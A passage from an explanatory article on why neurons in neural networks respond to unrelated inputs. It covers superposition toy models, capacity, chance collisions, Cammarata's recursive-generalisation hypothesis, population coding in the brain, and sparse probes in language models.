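Correlations between features also affected their arrangement. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room, or side by side where there wasn't. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other, where they could not collide. If real networks behave this way, the concepts that share a neuron depend partly on these correlations. Different networks trained on similar data could then combine the same unrelated concepts, so comparing networks would not reliably expose polysemantic neurons.

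### Only some of the toy models have neurons

The network that produced the pentagon has no neurons in its hidden layer, although the pentagon is often used to illustrate polysemantic neurons. No nonlinear function acts on h, so its axes are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but not what individual neurons will look like.

The team added a second ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx). This made the hidden axes privileged, so the weights showed directly which features each neuron responded to. Using ten features and five neurons, the researchers trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss. At low sparsity, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity rose, some neurons began to represent several, and over a range of sparsity levels the same network had both monosemantic and polysemantic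 neurons.

This model has an acknowledged weakness. The hidden ReLU doesn't help with copying the input, so training tends to find ways around it, such as making all activations positive. A further experiment therefore used a task that requires a nonlinear function, computing the absolute value of each feature. One way to do this is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which uses two neurons per feature. Forty neurons can handle 20 features this way, but when given 100 sparse features, the trained networks handled more than 20 by sharing neurons between features.

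Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so their strongest activations come from one feature and their weaker ones from a mixture. Real networks show the same pattern, which makes this one of the toy model's better predictions.

Some neurons represented two features unequally. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then writes to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. An input with A at 1 gives an activation of 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. An input with B at −1 gives an activation of ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only a false 0.25 to A's. Almost all the interference is therefore from A to B's output. A second neuron, active when A is present, pushes B's output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

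Even toy models do not have to develop polysemantic neurons. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer designed a version with many more neurons and a different training method, and obtained monosemantic networks that performed no worse, at least in some limits.

### Storing features and computing with them

A layer that can store many features can't necessarily compute that many new ones. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that compute, for chosen pairs of on–off features, whether both are present. A layer of width m can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m. But a network of fixed depth and precision that is flexible enough to compute any task in this family can produce at most about m²/log m outputs. The limit applies to the whole family, so a network built for one particular task might exceed it.

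It is also unclear how readily training produces such shared computations. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The loss was lower than it would have been if the network had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which seemed to show that the neurons were sharing the computation. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

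Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and found that the result depended on the loss function. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100, with five to seven neurons computing each feature and each neuron contributing to ten to twelve features. Superposition in computation is possible, but in this task it needed an unusual loss function. That weakens the argument from storage, because MLP layers in real networks compute new features as well as passing on old ones.

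### Capacity

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treat dimensions as a resource that training divides among features. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. It equals 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as the overlaps grow. Each of two opposite features has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the pentagon reaches this limit with 5 × 2/5 = 2. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

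Scherlis and colleagues derived how capacity should be divided among features in a simplified model with a quadratic activation function. Very important features each get a whole dimension, and unimportant ones get nothing. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions, and the division is optimal when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them.

Whether sharing occurs depends on a statistic called kurtosis, which is high when a value is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Features above that can share dimensions, but below it the optimal division is all or nothing. For a feature that is simply on or off, the kurtosis exceeds 3 if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs, and at 5% it is already about 18. (A feature that is almost always on also qualifies.)

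This explanation of why sparsity matters doesn't rely on the particular shapes that Elhage and colleagues found, which do seem to depend on the model. In the quadratic version, features tend to share dimensions in one large block rather than in small polygons. When Redwood replicated the original experiments, it found that the conditions for sharing changed considerably with the activation function.

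### An attempt to force features onto neurons

If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, penalizing it should make neurons easier to interpret. In the toy models, adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations removes superposition but increases the loss.

*Softmax Linear Units* (2022), an earlier paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a similar test on real language models. The researchers replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by that neuron's share in a softmax over the whole layer. The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest number getting most of the total. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature concentrated in one neuron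 therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over many neurons becomes much weaker.

People who didn't know which model a neuron came from found a clear interpretation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text, so the researchers had to add a normalisation step after it to recover the lost performance. That step can enlarge weak activations again, so features spread over many neurons may remain but be harder to see. The researchers suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to interpret by hiding others more deeply.

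The experiment shows that architecture affects how many neurons people can interpret, and its side effects are what we would expect from superposition. But the raters judged neurons quickly from examples of their activity, and as in the earlier studies, this can make a neuron look simpler than it is.

### Superposition in trained language models

Several groups easily replicated the main toy results, so there is little doubt about what happens in these small networks. The implications for large networks are less certain. The toy features are independent numbers that the researchers chose, and in most of the experiments the network's only task is to reproduce them. A language model has to predict text, and nobody knows what its features are or how many it has. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of neuron types to carry over, but they were much less confident about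 the geometry, which they described as almost "too elegant to be true".

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could explain why larger language models make better predictions. They used a toy model much like the original and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks weights. Reversing the rule kept the vector for every feature near length 1. When few features shared dimensions, the loss depended on how common the features the model left out were. When all features shared dimensions, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This happens because the average squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions is about 1/m.

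They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction is the token's row in the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

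This is only limited evidence about neurons. With over 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of a few thousand dimensions, the tokens' directions must overlap, whatever training does. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so that match doesn't show that training arranged them in any special way. The match with the loss is more informative, but wider models are usually deeper as well, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the errors made in the intermediate layers shrink at a similar rate. They measured only the output head, which takes its input from the residual stream rather than from neurons. The study supports superposition of tokens at the end of a language model but doesn't test the features in its MLP layers.

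Superposition can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make the network fail. In the toy models, this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, because a small change could activate many overlapping directions at once. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on small artificial classifiers followed the overlaps between classes, and that attacks stopped working when every class had its own dimension. But attempts to count features in real image networks have given conflicting results on whether training a network to resist attacks reduces the number of features. These studies do not show that superposition is the usual cause of vulnerability.

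Experiments that change the number of neurons test more directly whether networks share neurons because they have too few. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On artificial logic tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where the neurons had represented the most features. It also improved the accuracy of several image classifiers. The results fit the explanation that networks share neurons because they are short of them. Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because they activate only some of their neurons on each token and can therefore have many more of them. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

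Shi and colleagues list other possible causes of polysemantic neurons, including rotated features and collisions that arise by chance during training. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

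## Other reasons a neuron may respond to unrelated inputs

Under the superposition hypothesis, features share neurons because a layer has fewer neurons than features. If that is the whole explanation, the sharing should stop once the layer has more neurons than features, and preventing it in a smaller layer should make the network worse at its task. Other explanations predict a different result in at least one of these cases.

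The rotation described earlier is the simplest other reason a neuron may respond to unrelated inputs. It can make neurons polysemantic without superposition, so Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by how well a decoder recovers each feature.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

A network starts training with random weights, so two features can by chance have their largest initial weight on the same neuron. Lecomte et al. showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that training can strengthen this overlap instead of removing it, even when the network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. They call the result incidental polysemanticity.

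Suppose each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random. Two given features choose the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is n(n − 1)/2m. The same arithmetic explains why a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. For 100 features it gives:

| Neurons | Expected colliding pairs | Chance of no collision |
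|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average. Reducing that average below one takes roughly n²/2 neurons for n features, or about 5,000 neurons for 100 features and 50 million for 10,000.

At the start of training, though, every feature has small weights on all the neurons, so something must then concentrate it on one. Regularisation can do this, commonly by adding a penalty to the loss for the total size of the activations. A feature whose direction has length 1 produces activations that add up to 1.41 if it uses two neurons equally, but 1 if it uses a single neuron. In the toy model of superposition, the part of the loss that penalises missing features raises each of a feature's weights in proportion to that weight's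 size, while the penalty on activations lowers them all by the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows as the others shrink to zero, and if two features have their largest weight on the same neuron, that neuron ends up representing both. Lecomte et al. found that noise in the neurons' activity can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

Training removes some collisions. If both features have positive weights on the shared neuron, each causes a false reading of the other, and the loss pushes them apart. If the weights have opposite signs, a ReLU removes the false reading, and nothing in the loss separates the features as long as they don't occur together. About half of random pairs have opposite signs, so we might expect two or three of the five collisions to remain. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports the mathematical result that a constant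 fraction of the collisions can always end in polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features.

The argument is weaker for data in which features often occur together. Two features with opposite signs cancel when both are present, so the loss would then penalise the collision, and long training might remove it. Chance also produces few polysemantic neurons when neurons greatly outnumber features. In the example with 1,000 neurons, about 95 would represent at least one feature, and only about one in 20 of those would represent more than one. Chance could produce many polysemantic neurons only if there were nearly as many features as neurons, or more, and then superposition may also contribute. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same research, presents chance as a second origin of polysemanticity that is compatible with superposition.

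If features share a neuron by chance, two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights should combine different pairs of features, and separating the pairs should reduce accuracy only slightly. Under superposition, the pairs should depend partly on which features occur together in the data, and separating them should reduce accuracy more.

### Equally good networks with different neurons

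The training procedure can matter even more than the starting weights. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) used artificial inputs with 512 features, of which eight were active on average. A random projection compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of 1,024 neurons had to recover the original values. The input was therefore in superposition, but the layer had two neurons for every feature.

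The researchers tested each neuron by presenting the features one at a time and adding up the neuron's activations. They counted it as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of the total came from one feature. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four features had neurons that responded mostly to one feature but missed the threshold. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features.

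A shortage of neurons can't explain why some networks were polysemantic, because other networks of the same size were equally accurate without polysemantic neurons. Chance collisions don't explain the results well either. Placing 512 features on 1,024 neurons at random would produce about 128 pairs of features that share a neuron, but the network with the highest learning rate had almost none. Perhaps the collisions disappeared because several features were usually active at once, so sharing a neuron would have increased the loss.

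The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases (constants added before the ReLU), which suppress weak interference as in the toy model of superposition, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1, which at first prevented every neuron from activating. A small weight decay pulled the biases back towards zero until learning began, and was switched off for the second half of training. Networks at all learning rates then became highly monosemantic, with slightly lower loss than before.

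On a second task, which required absolute values, a negative starting bias worked only with a high learning rate or less weight decay. The more monosemantic networks had lower loss on that task, whereas a shortage of neurons would lead us to expect higher loss. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, as many as there were input dimensions. Together these neurons computed a roughly linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Neurons also became more polysemantic when a typical input had about as many active features as the input had dimensions.

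Jermyn and colleagues chose tasks for which their artificial features were useful, and they knew in advance what each neuron should represent. Nobody knows this for a language model. Their result still shows that a polysemantic neuron can result from the path training took, in which case changing the training procedure should remove it without making the network larger or less accurate.

### Calculations that need a mixture

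A neuron can also combine two quantities because a calculation requires the combination. Ordinary MLP neurons compute weighted sums, so they can't multiply two numbers x and y directly. But a product is a difference of two squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Each square depends on one number, either the sum or the difference, and ReLU neurons can approximate its curve with straight pieces. For x and y between 0 and 1, eight neurons give the product to within 0.016:

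- Four neurons compute ReLU(x + y − t), with t equal to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.
- Two compute ReLU(x − y − t), with t equal to 0 and 0.5.
- Two compute ReLU(y − x − t), with the same values of t.

The output weights are 1/8 where t is 0 and 1/4 elsewhere, with a minus sign for the neurons that use a difference. If x is 1 and y is 0.5, the first four activations are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add 0.5625 to the output. The other neurons subtract 0.0625, which leaves 0.5, the correct product.

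Suppose x is a price and y a quantity. Someone who varied them one at a time would find a neuron that responds both to high prices and to large quantities, and might report that it has two meanings. Superposition is not involved, because the layer has eight neurons for two features. We could say instead that the neuron has one meaning, the sum of price and quantity, although few people would think to list that as a feature.

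Adding neurons would make the straight pieces shorter and the product more accurate, but each neuron would still mix the two quantities. The quantities would share neurons even when both are present on every input, which is where superposition works worst. This explanation suits quantities that a network has to combine, but it is hard to imagine a calculation that needs to add signals for lipstick and wild boars. The construction shows only that a network could multiply this way, and networks with gated neurons have less need to because each gated neuron already multiplies two weighted sums.

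### One concept that observers miss

The inputs that activate a neuron may have something in common that the observer doesn't know about. For example, a neuron might track the entropy of a gas, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the gas's overall state. The neuron's activation would rise when the gas became hotter, and also when two different gases mixed. An observer who had never studied thermodynamics would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

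If the neuron tracks entropy, it should respond equally to changes that increase entropy by the same amount. For example, removing a wall between equal volumes of helium and neon, one mole of each, increases their entropy by 2R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. Heating the two gases at fixed volume from 300 to about 476 kelvin increases it by the same amount. If heat and mixing were unrelated features sharing a neuron, we would have no reason to expect equal responses. Without a prediction like this, the explanation could be applied to any neuron, since it might be tracking something that nobody has named.

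In a simpler version, observers overlook the form of the input, as with the word detectors that Ait Hou and Hwa found. Inputs that seem unrelated can also be linked by the neuron's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention the name.

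Ablation could distinguish such a neuron from one in superposition. Removing the former should make the same word less likely for both kinds of input, whereas removing a neuron that serves two unrelated features should impair two different outputs. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

### Meanings that branch step by step

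In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the network for which he and his colleagues first proposed it. He calls his alternative recursive generalisation and labels the essay a working hypothesis.

According to this hypothesis, a neuron acquires new meanings during training that are close to its existing ones. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The first change follows spelling and the second follows meaning, so "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing obvious in common. Superposition, by contrast, would combine features because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

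If Cammarata is right, intermediate meanings should link a neuron's distant ones and appear before them in training. He reports seeing this wherever he has followed neurons through training. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and chose the least understandable neurons he could find, they too had begun responding to related things. But people can find a path of small steps between almost any two ideas. A useful baseline for chance would be how often judges find equally convincing links between the meanings of two different neurons.

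The two hypotheses also make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, neurons in a smaller network should combine more unrelated things. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. Kong and colleagues' earlier finding that splitting neurons reduces polysemanticity fits both hypotheses, since extra neurons would also let a broad neuron divide into narrower ones.

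Cammarata also reports that architectural changes alone, with the same model size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. This agrees with Jermyn and colleagues' result that networks of equal size can differ greatly in how many neurons are polysemantic. However, the evidence comes from one image classifier and depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

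Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that led to the superposition hypothesis, in which a car detector sends its signal to neurons that mostly detect dogs. If the network had stored "car" as a combination of those neurons, a later neuron should read that combination, and he says that none does. In passages quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, he counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If the dog neurons detect such a pose, that would explain the signal from the car detector without superposition. The circuit was the clearest case of a network mixing features it had already separated, and Cammarata knows of no second published example, so his reading would leave the argument from circuits much weaker.

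He now describes the neuron for cat faces and car fronts as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it too, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. These new cases are better evidence than reinterpreting the old pictures, because a description that fits only cats and cars would not cover them. But V shapes do not obviously explain why the neuron also responded to cat legs, as Olah and colleagues found, or why feature visualisation produced eyes and whiskers. Testing it on drawings of plain V shapes, like the artificial curves used to test curve detectors, would show how much of the response comes from the shape alone.

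Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B are that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The poles appear to be the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with a different meaning on each side could count as two clean poles. Cammarata says the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. The cutoff matters because the strongest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's causal effect, as Oikarinen and Weng found.

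Better tools can also show that seemingly unrelated inputs are linked. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

The increase over earlier results is hard to measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL, compared with the 1.7% that he and his colleagues could explain in 2023. But the 2023 work tested how well explanations predicted activations, not whether each neuron had one main meaning. thezvi makes a similar objection to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later technical companion paper, reports further tests of neurons in language models.

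Some of the first responses were extremely enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball was hopeful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right but have misjudged how much the result matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, did not accept the essay's conclusions.

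The most specific criticism came from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. His objection affects the percentages more than the explanation. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as two meanings, the neuron that detects them is polysemantic, but it may still have become so by branching rather than because the network ran out of neurons.

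## The case for groups of neurons

A polysemantic neuron's activation alone can't show which of its meanings is present in the input. But when two neurons share one meaning and otherwise respond to different things, and both are active, the shared meaning is the most likely explanation. Researchers who take small groups of neurons as the basic unit build on this idea, which neuroscientists were debating decades before anyone studied the internals of deep networks.

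### Single cells and populations in the brain

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow set out five "dogmas" about neurons and perception. One was that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Another was that each high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as the things we have words for. Barlow expected a handful of these neurons to be active at a time, so his view was less extreme than the idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that represents one familiar person. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, that idea came from Jerome Lettvin in the 1960s.

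In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed a different unit, a group of neurons he called a cell assembly. He suggested that neurons that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections until activity in some of them sets off the rest. An assembly can represent something even if a few of its members fail to respond.

In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that a population of neurons can indicate the direction of a movement precisely even though each neuron does so only roughly. They recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys during arm movements. Each neuron responded most strongly to movement in one direction, its preferred direction, but also responded to a wide range of others. They represented each neuron as an arrow in its preferred direction, multiplied the arrow by the change in the neuron's activity, and added up all the arrows. The sum, called the population vector,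 pointed in the direction of the movement.

A simplified version has four neurons that prefer right, up, left and down. The activity of each changes by the cosine of the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction. If the arm moves 30° above right, the changes are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. Multiplying an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction by that neuron's change and adding the four results gives an arrow that goes 1.73 right and 1 up, which is 30° above right. The activity of the neuron that prefers right isn't enough to determine this direction, because it would be the same for a movement 30° below right.

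Evidence for highly selective neurons came from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their description of another neuron, which responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name.

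These neurons were not perfectly selective, however. The Aniston neuron did not respond to pictures of her beside Brad Pitt, but it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* describes one neuron for both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another for a spider and a snake. As with artificial neurons, observers can disagree about whether these are two meanings or one. Many other neurons probably respond to Aniston too, because the researchers recorded from only a tiny fraction of each patient's neurons and would almost certainly have missed hers if it were the only one.

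Other neurons combine several variables. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied this "mixed selectivity" in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in planning and decisions. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that the useful kind is nonlinear, meaning that a neuron's response to two variables together differs from the sum of its responses to each.

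Suppose one neuron is active when the task is A and another when the picture is B, and a monkey should move only if exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of the two neurons followed by a threshold can do this. Adding a third neuron that is active only when both are true makes it possible, since the first activation plus the second minus twice the third is 1 when the monkey should move and 0 otherwise. The third neuron is useful because it mixes the two variables. Superposition is not involved, because the group has three neurons for two variables.

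It is uncertain how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in two areas of the monkey brain, with more in the prefrontal area than in the other. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some prefrontal neurons that responded only to numbers or only to decisions, and others that combined them. The recordings therefore fit a population containing both selective and mixed neurons better than one made up entirely of either kind.

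### Distributed representations

Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart brought the idea of groups to artificial networks in 1986. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over several neurons represents each concept, and each neuron helps represent several concepts, so polysemantic neurons are an expected part of the design.

With four neurons, we could represent four concepts using one neuron each, or six concepts using a different pair of neurons each. With ten neurons and three per concept, there are 120 possible patterns. But patterns can be ambiguous if two concepts occur together. If the concept for neurons 1 and 2 occurs with the concept for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, just as they are when the concept for neurons 1 and 3 occurs with the concept for neurons 2 and 4. As with superposition, the scheme works best when few concepts are present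 at a time.

### Five unreliable neurons

Distributed patterns can also be more reliable than the neurons that form them. Suppose that five neurons are each active on 90% of the inputs that contain a concept and on 10% of the inputs that don't, and that their errors are independent. If we treat at least four active neurons as an alarm, the chance of an alarm when the concept is present is

5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 91.9%

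and the chance of a false alarm when it is absent is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.046%

The difference matters most for rare concepts. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs contain the concept. A single neuron would detect 900 of them but also be active on 99,900 of the other inputs, so fewer than one in 100 of its detections would be correct. The group would detect about 919, with about 460 false positives.

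| Alarm when | Detected when present | False alarms when absent | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen neuron is active | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 are active | 99.1% | 0.86% | 10.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 are active | 91.9% | 0.046% | 66.7% |
| All 5 are active | 59.0% | 0.001% | 98.3% |

The group makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single neuron when the threshold is three or four neurons. Requiring all five makes nearly every detection correct but misses 41% of the inputs that contain the concept.

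This calculation depends heavily on the neurons' false alarms being independent. If all five neurons had the same false alarms, the group would be no better than one neuron. Even a small overlap removes most of the group's advantage. Suppose that 1% of the inputs without the concept contain something related to it that activates all five neurons, and that each neuron is also active on about 9.1% of the remaining inputs. Each neuron's overall false alarm rate is still 10%, and the correlation between the false alarms of any two neurons is only 0.09. But the group's false alarm rate rises from 0.046% to 1.03%, and the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 66.7% to 8.2%.

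Adding more neurons doesn't solve this. If each neuron's reading has noise with variance σ², and the noise of any two neurons has correlation ρ, the average of n readings has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each neuron's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two neurons have correlation ρ = 0.1, the variance of the group's average never falls below 0.1σ², so even an enormous group is no more precise than ten independent neurons. For polysemantic neurons, the errors are mostly their other meanings. Two neurons that both respond to cats and cars can't distinguish cats from cars, but a neuron for cats and cars and one for cats and bridges can do so together. The case for groups therefore requires the members to share one meaning and differ in the rest.

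### Weighted sums and joint firing

The word "group" can refer to two ways of combining neurons. The first is a weighted sum of a few activations, such as a₁ + a₂ + a₃. This is a direction in activation space with zero weight on every other neuron in the layer. With nonzero weights on all the neurons, it would be the kind of dense direction that many researchers prefer as the basic unit.

The second is a joint firing pattern, in which each neuron has to pass its own threshold. Suppose two neurons must both have activations above 1. The activations (1.2, 1.2) pass and (3, 0) do not. A rule that requires the sum to exceed 2 accepts both, because the first neuron's high activation makes up for the second neuron's zero. No choice of weights and threshold fixes this, since no straight line separates the region where both activations are above 1 from everything else, so joint firing is not a direction.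 The four-of-five rule is also a joint pattern, because it counts how many neurons are active and ignores how strongly.

A neuron in a later layer computes a weighted sum, so it can use the first kind of group directly. But the network generally needs further nonlinear steps to detect a joint pattern exactly.

### Sparse probes in language models

The most direct search for small groups of neurons in language models is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They used sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict whether the input has some property using at most k neurons. If a probe does well with k = 1, one neuron may be enough, but if it does badly with k = 1 and well with k = 3, the information may be spread over a small group.

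A layer of 3,000 neurons contains about 4.5 billion possible groups of three, so the researchers first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property. For small k, they then used an algorithm that finds the best group among those neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k neurons remained. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

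They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (of the inputs that have the property, the share the probe detects). A perfect probe has an F1 of 1. In the million-input example, one neuron has an F1 of about 0.02 and the four-of-five rule has about 0.77.

The clearest evidence for groups came from 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. The researchers looked for neurons that responded to the whole phrase but not to either word in another phrase. Many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. In a much larger collection of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Among 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 inputs that activated this neuron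 most were parts of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so they did not reveal its other meanings.

In a larger model, three neurons in the same layer all responded to "social security". Each could respond more strongly to something else, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Suppose "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 1, and an unrelated phrase gives one neuron 2 and the others 0. The unrelated phrase activates that one neuron more strongly, but its sum is only 2, compared with 3 for "social security".

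Two-word phrases are unusually well suited to being represented by small groups of neurons, because only one such phrase can end at a given token, so the signals for two phrases never add up by accident. Gurnee and colleagues expected that properties which vary continuously, or which require many small pieces of evidence, would be harder to represent this way. The phrases are therefore good evidence that small groups exist in early layers, but not that language models represent most concepts with them.

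The researchers also compared the 50 best individual neurons for each phrase with the 50 best from a set of random combinations of neurons. The individual neurons predicted the phrases better, which is evidence that the phrases don't lie along arbitrary directions. But random combinations are a weak baseline, and later comparisons use directions learned by transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer.

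Even when a probe on several neurons outperforms a probe on one, a group of neurons may not be the best description. A probe for athletes might need many neurons because each responds to a different sport. "Athlete" would then be a collection of narrower concepts, each with its own neuron, and none of the neurons would need to be polysemantic. Researchers can detect this case from the activations, because only one or two of the neurons would be active for any given athlete. A concept that combines several others is harder to rule out. "Living female soccer player" could need one neuron for being alive, one for gender and one for soccer, all of them monosemantic.

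### The French neuron

The same study also found features for which a single neuron seemed to be enough. Probing for the language of a text turned up neurons in the middle layers that were active on French and almost nothing else. Another neuron was active on the keyword "return" only in code written in the programming language Go.

To test whether the French neuron affected the model's predictions, they set its activation to zero throughout each text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

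The large drop in effect fits the idea that the bigger model spreads the information over more neurons, which would make a group a better unit there. It could also mean that the bigger model has a single good French neuron but relies less on it, because other neurons respond to specific French words and phrases. Removing neurons in groups would help distinguish these explanations.

Even the French neuron has exceptions, since it responds to French names in other languages. The researchers still consider it monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove, because any search could miss a rare second meaning.

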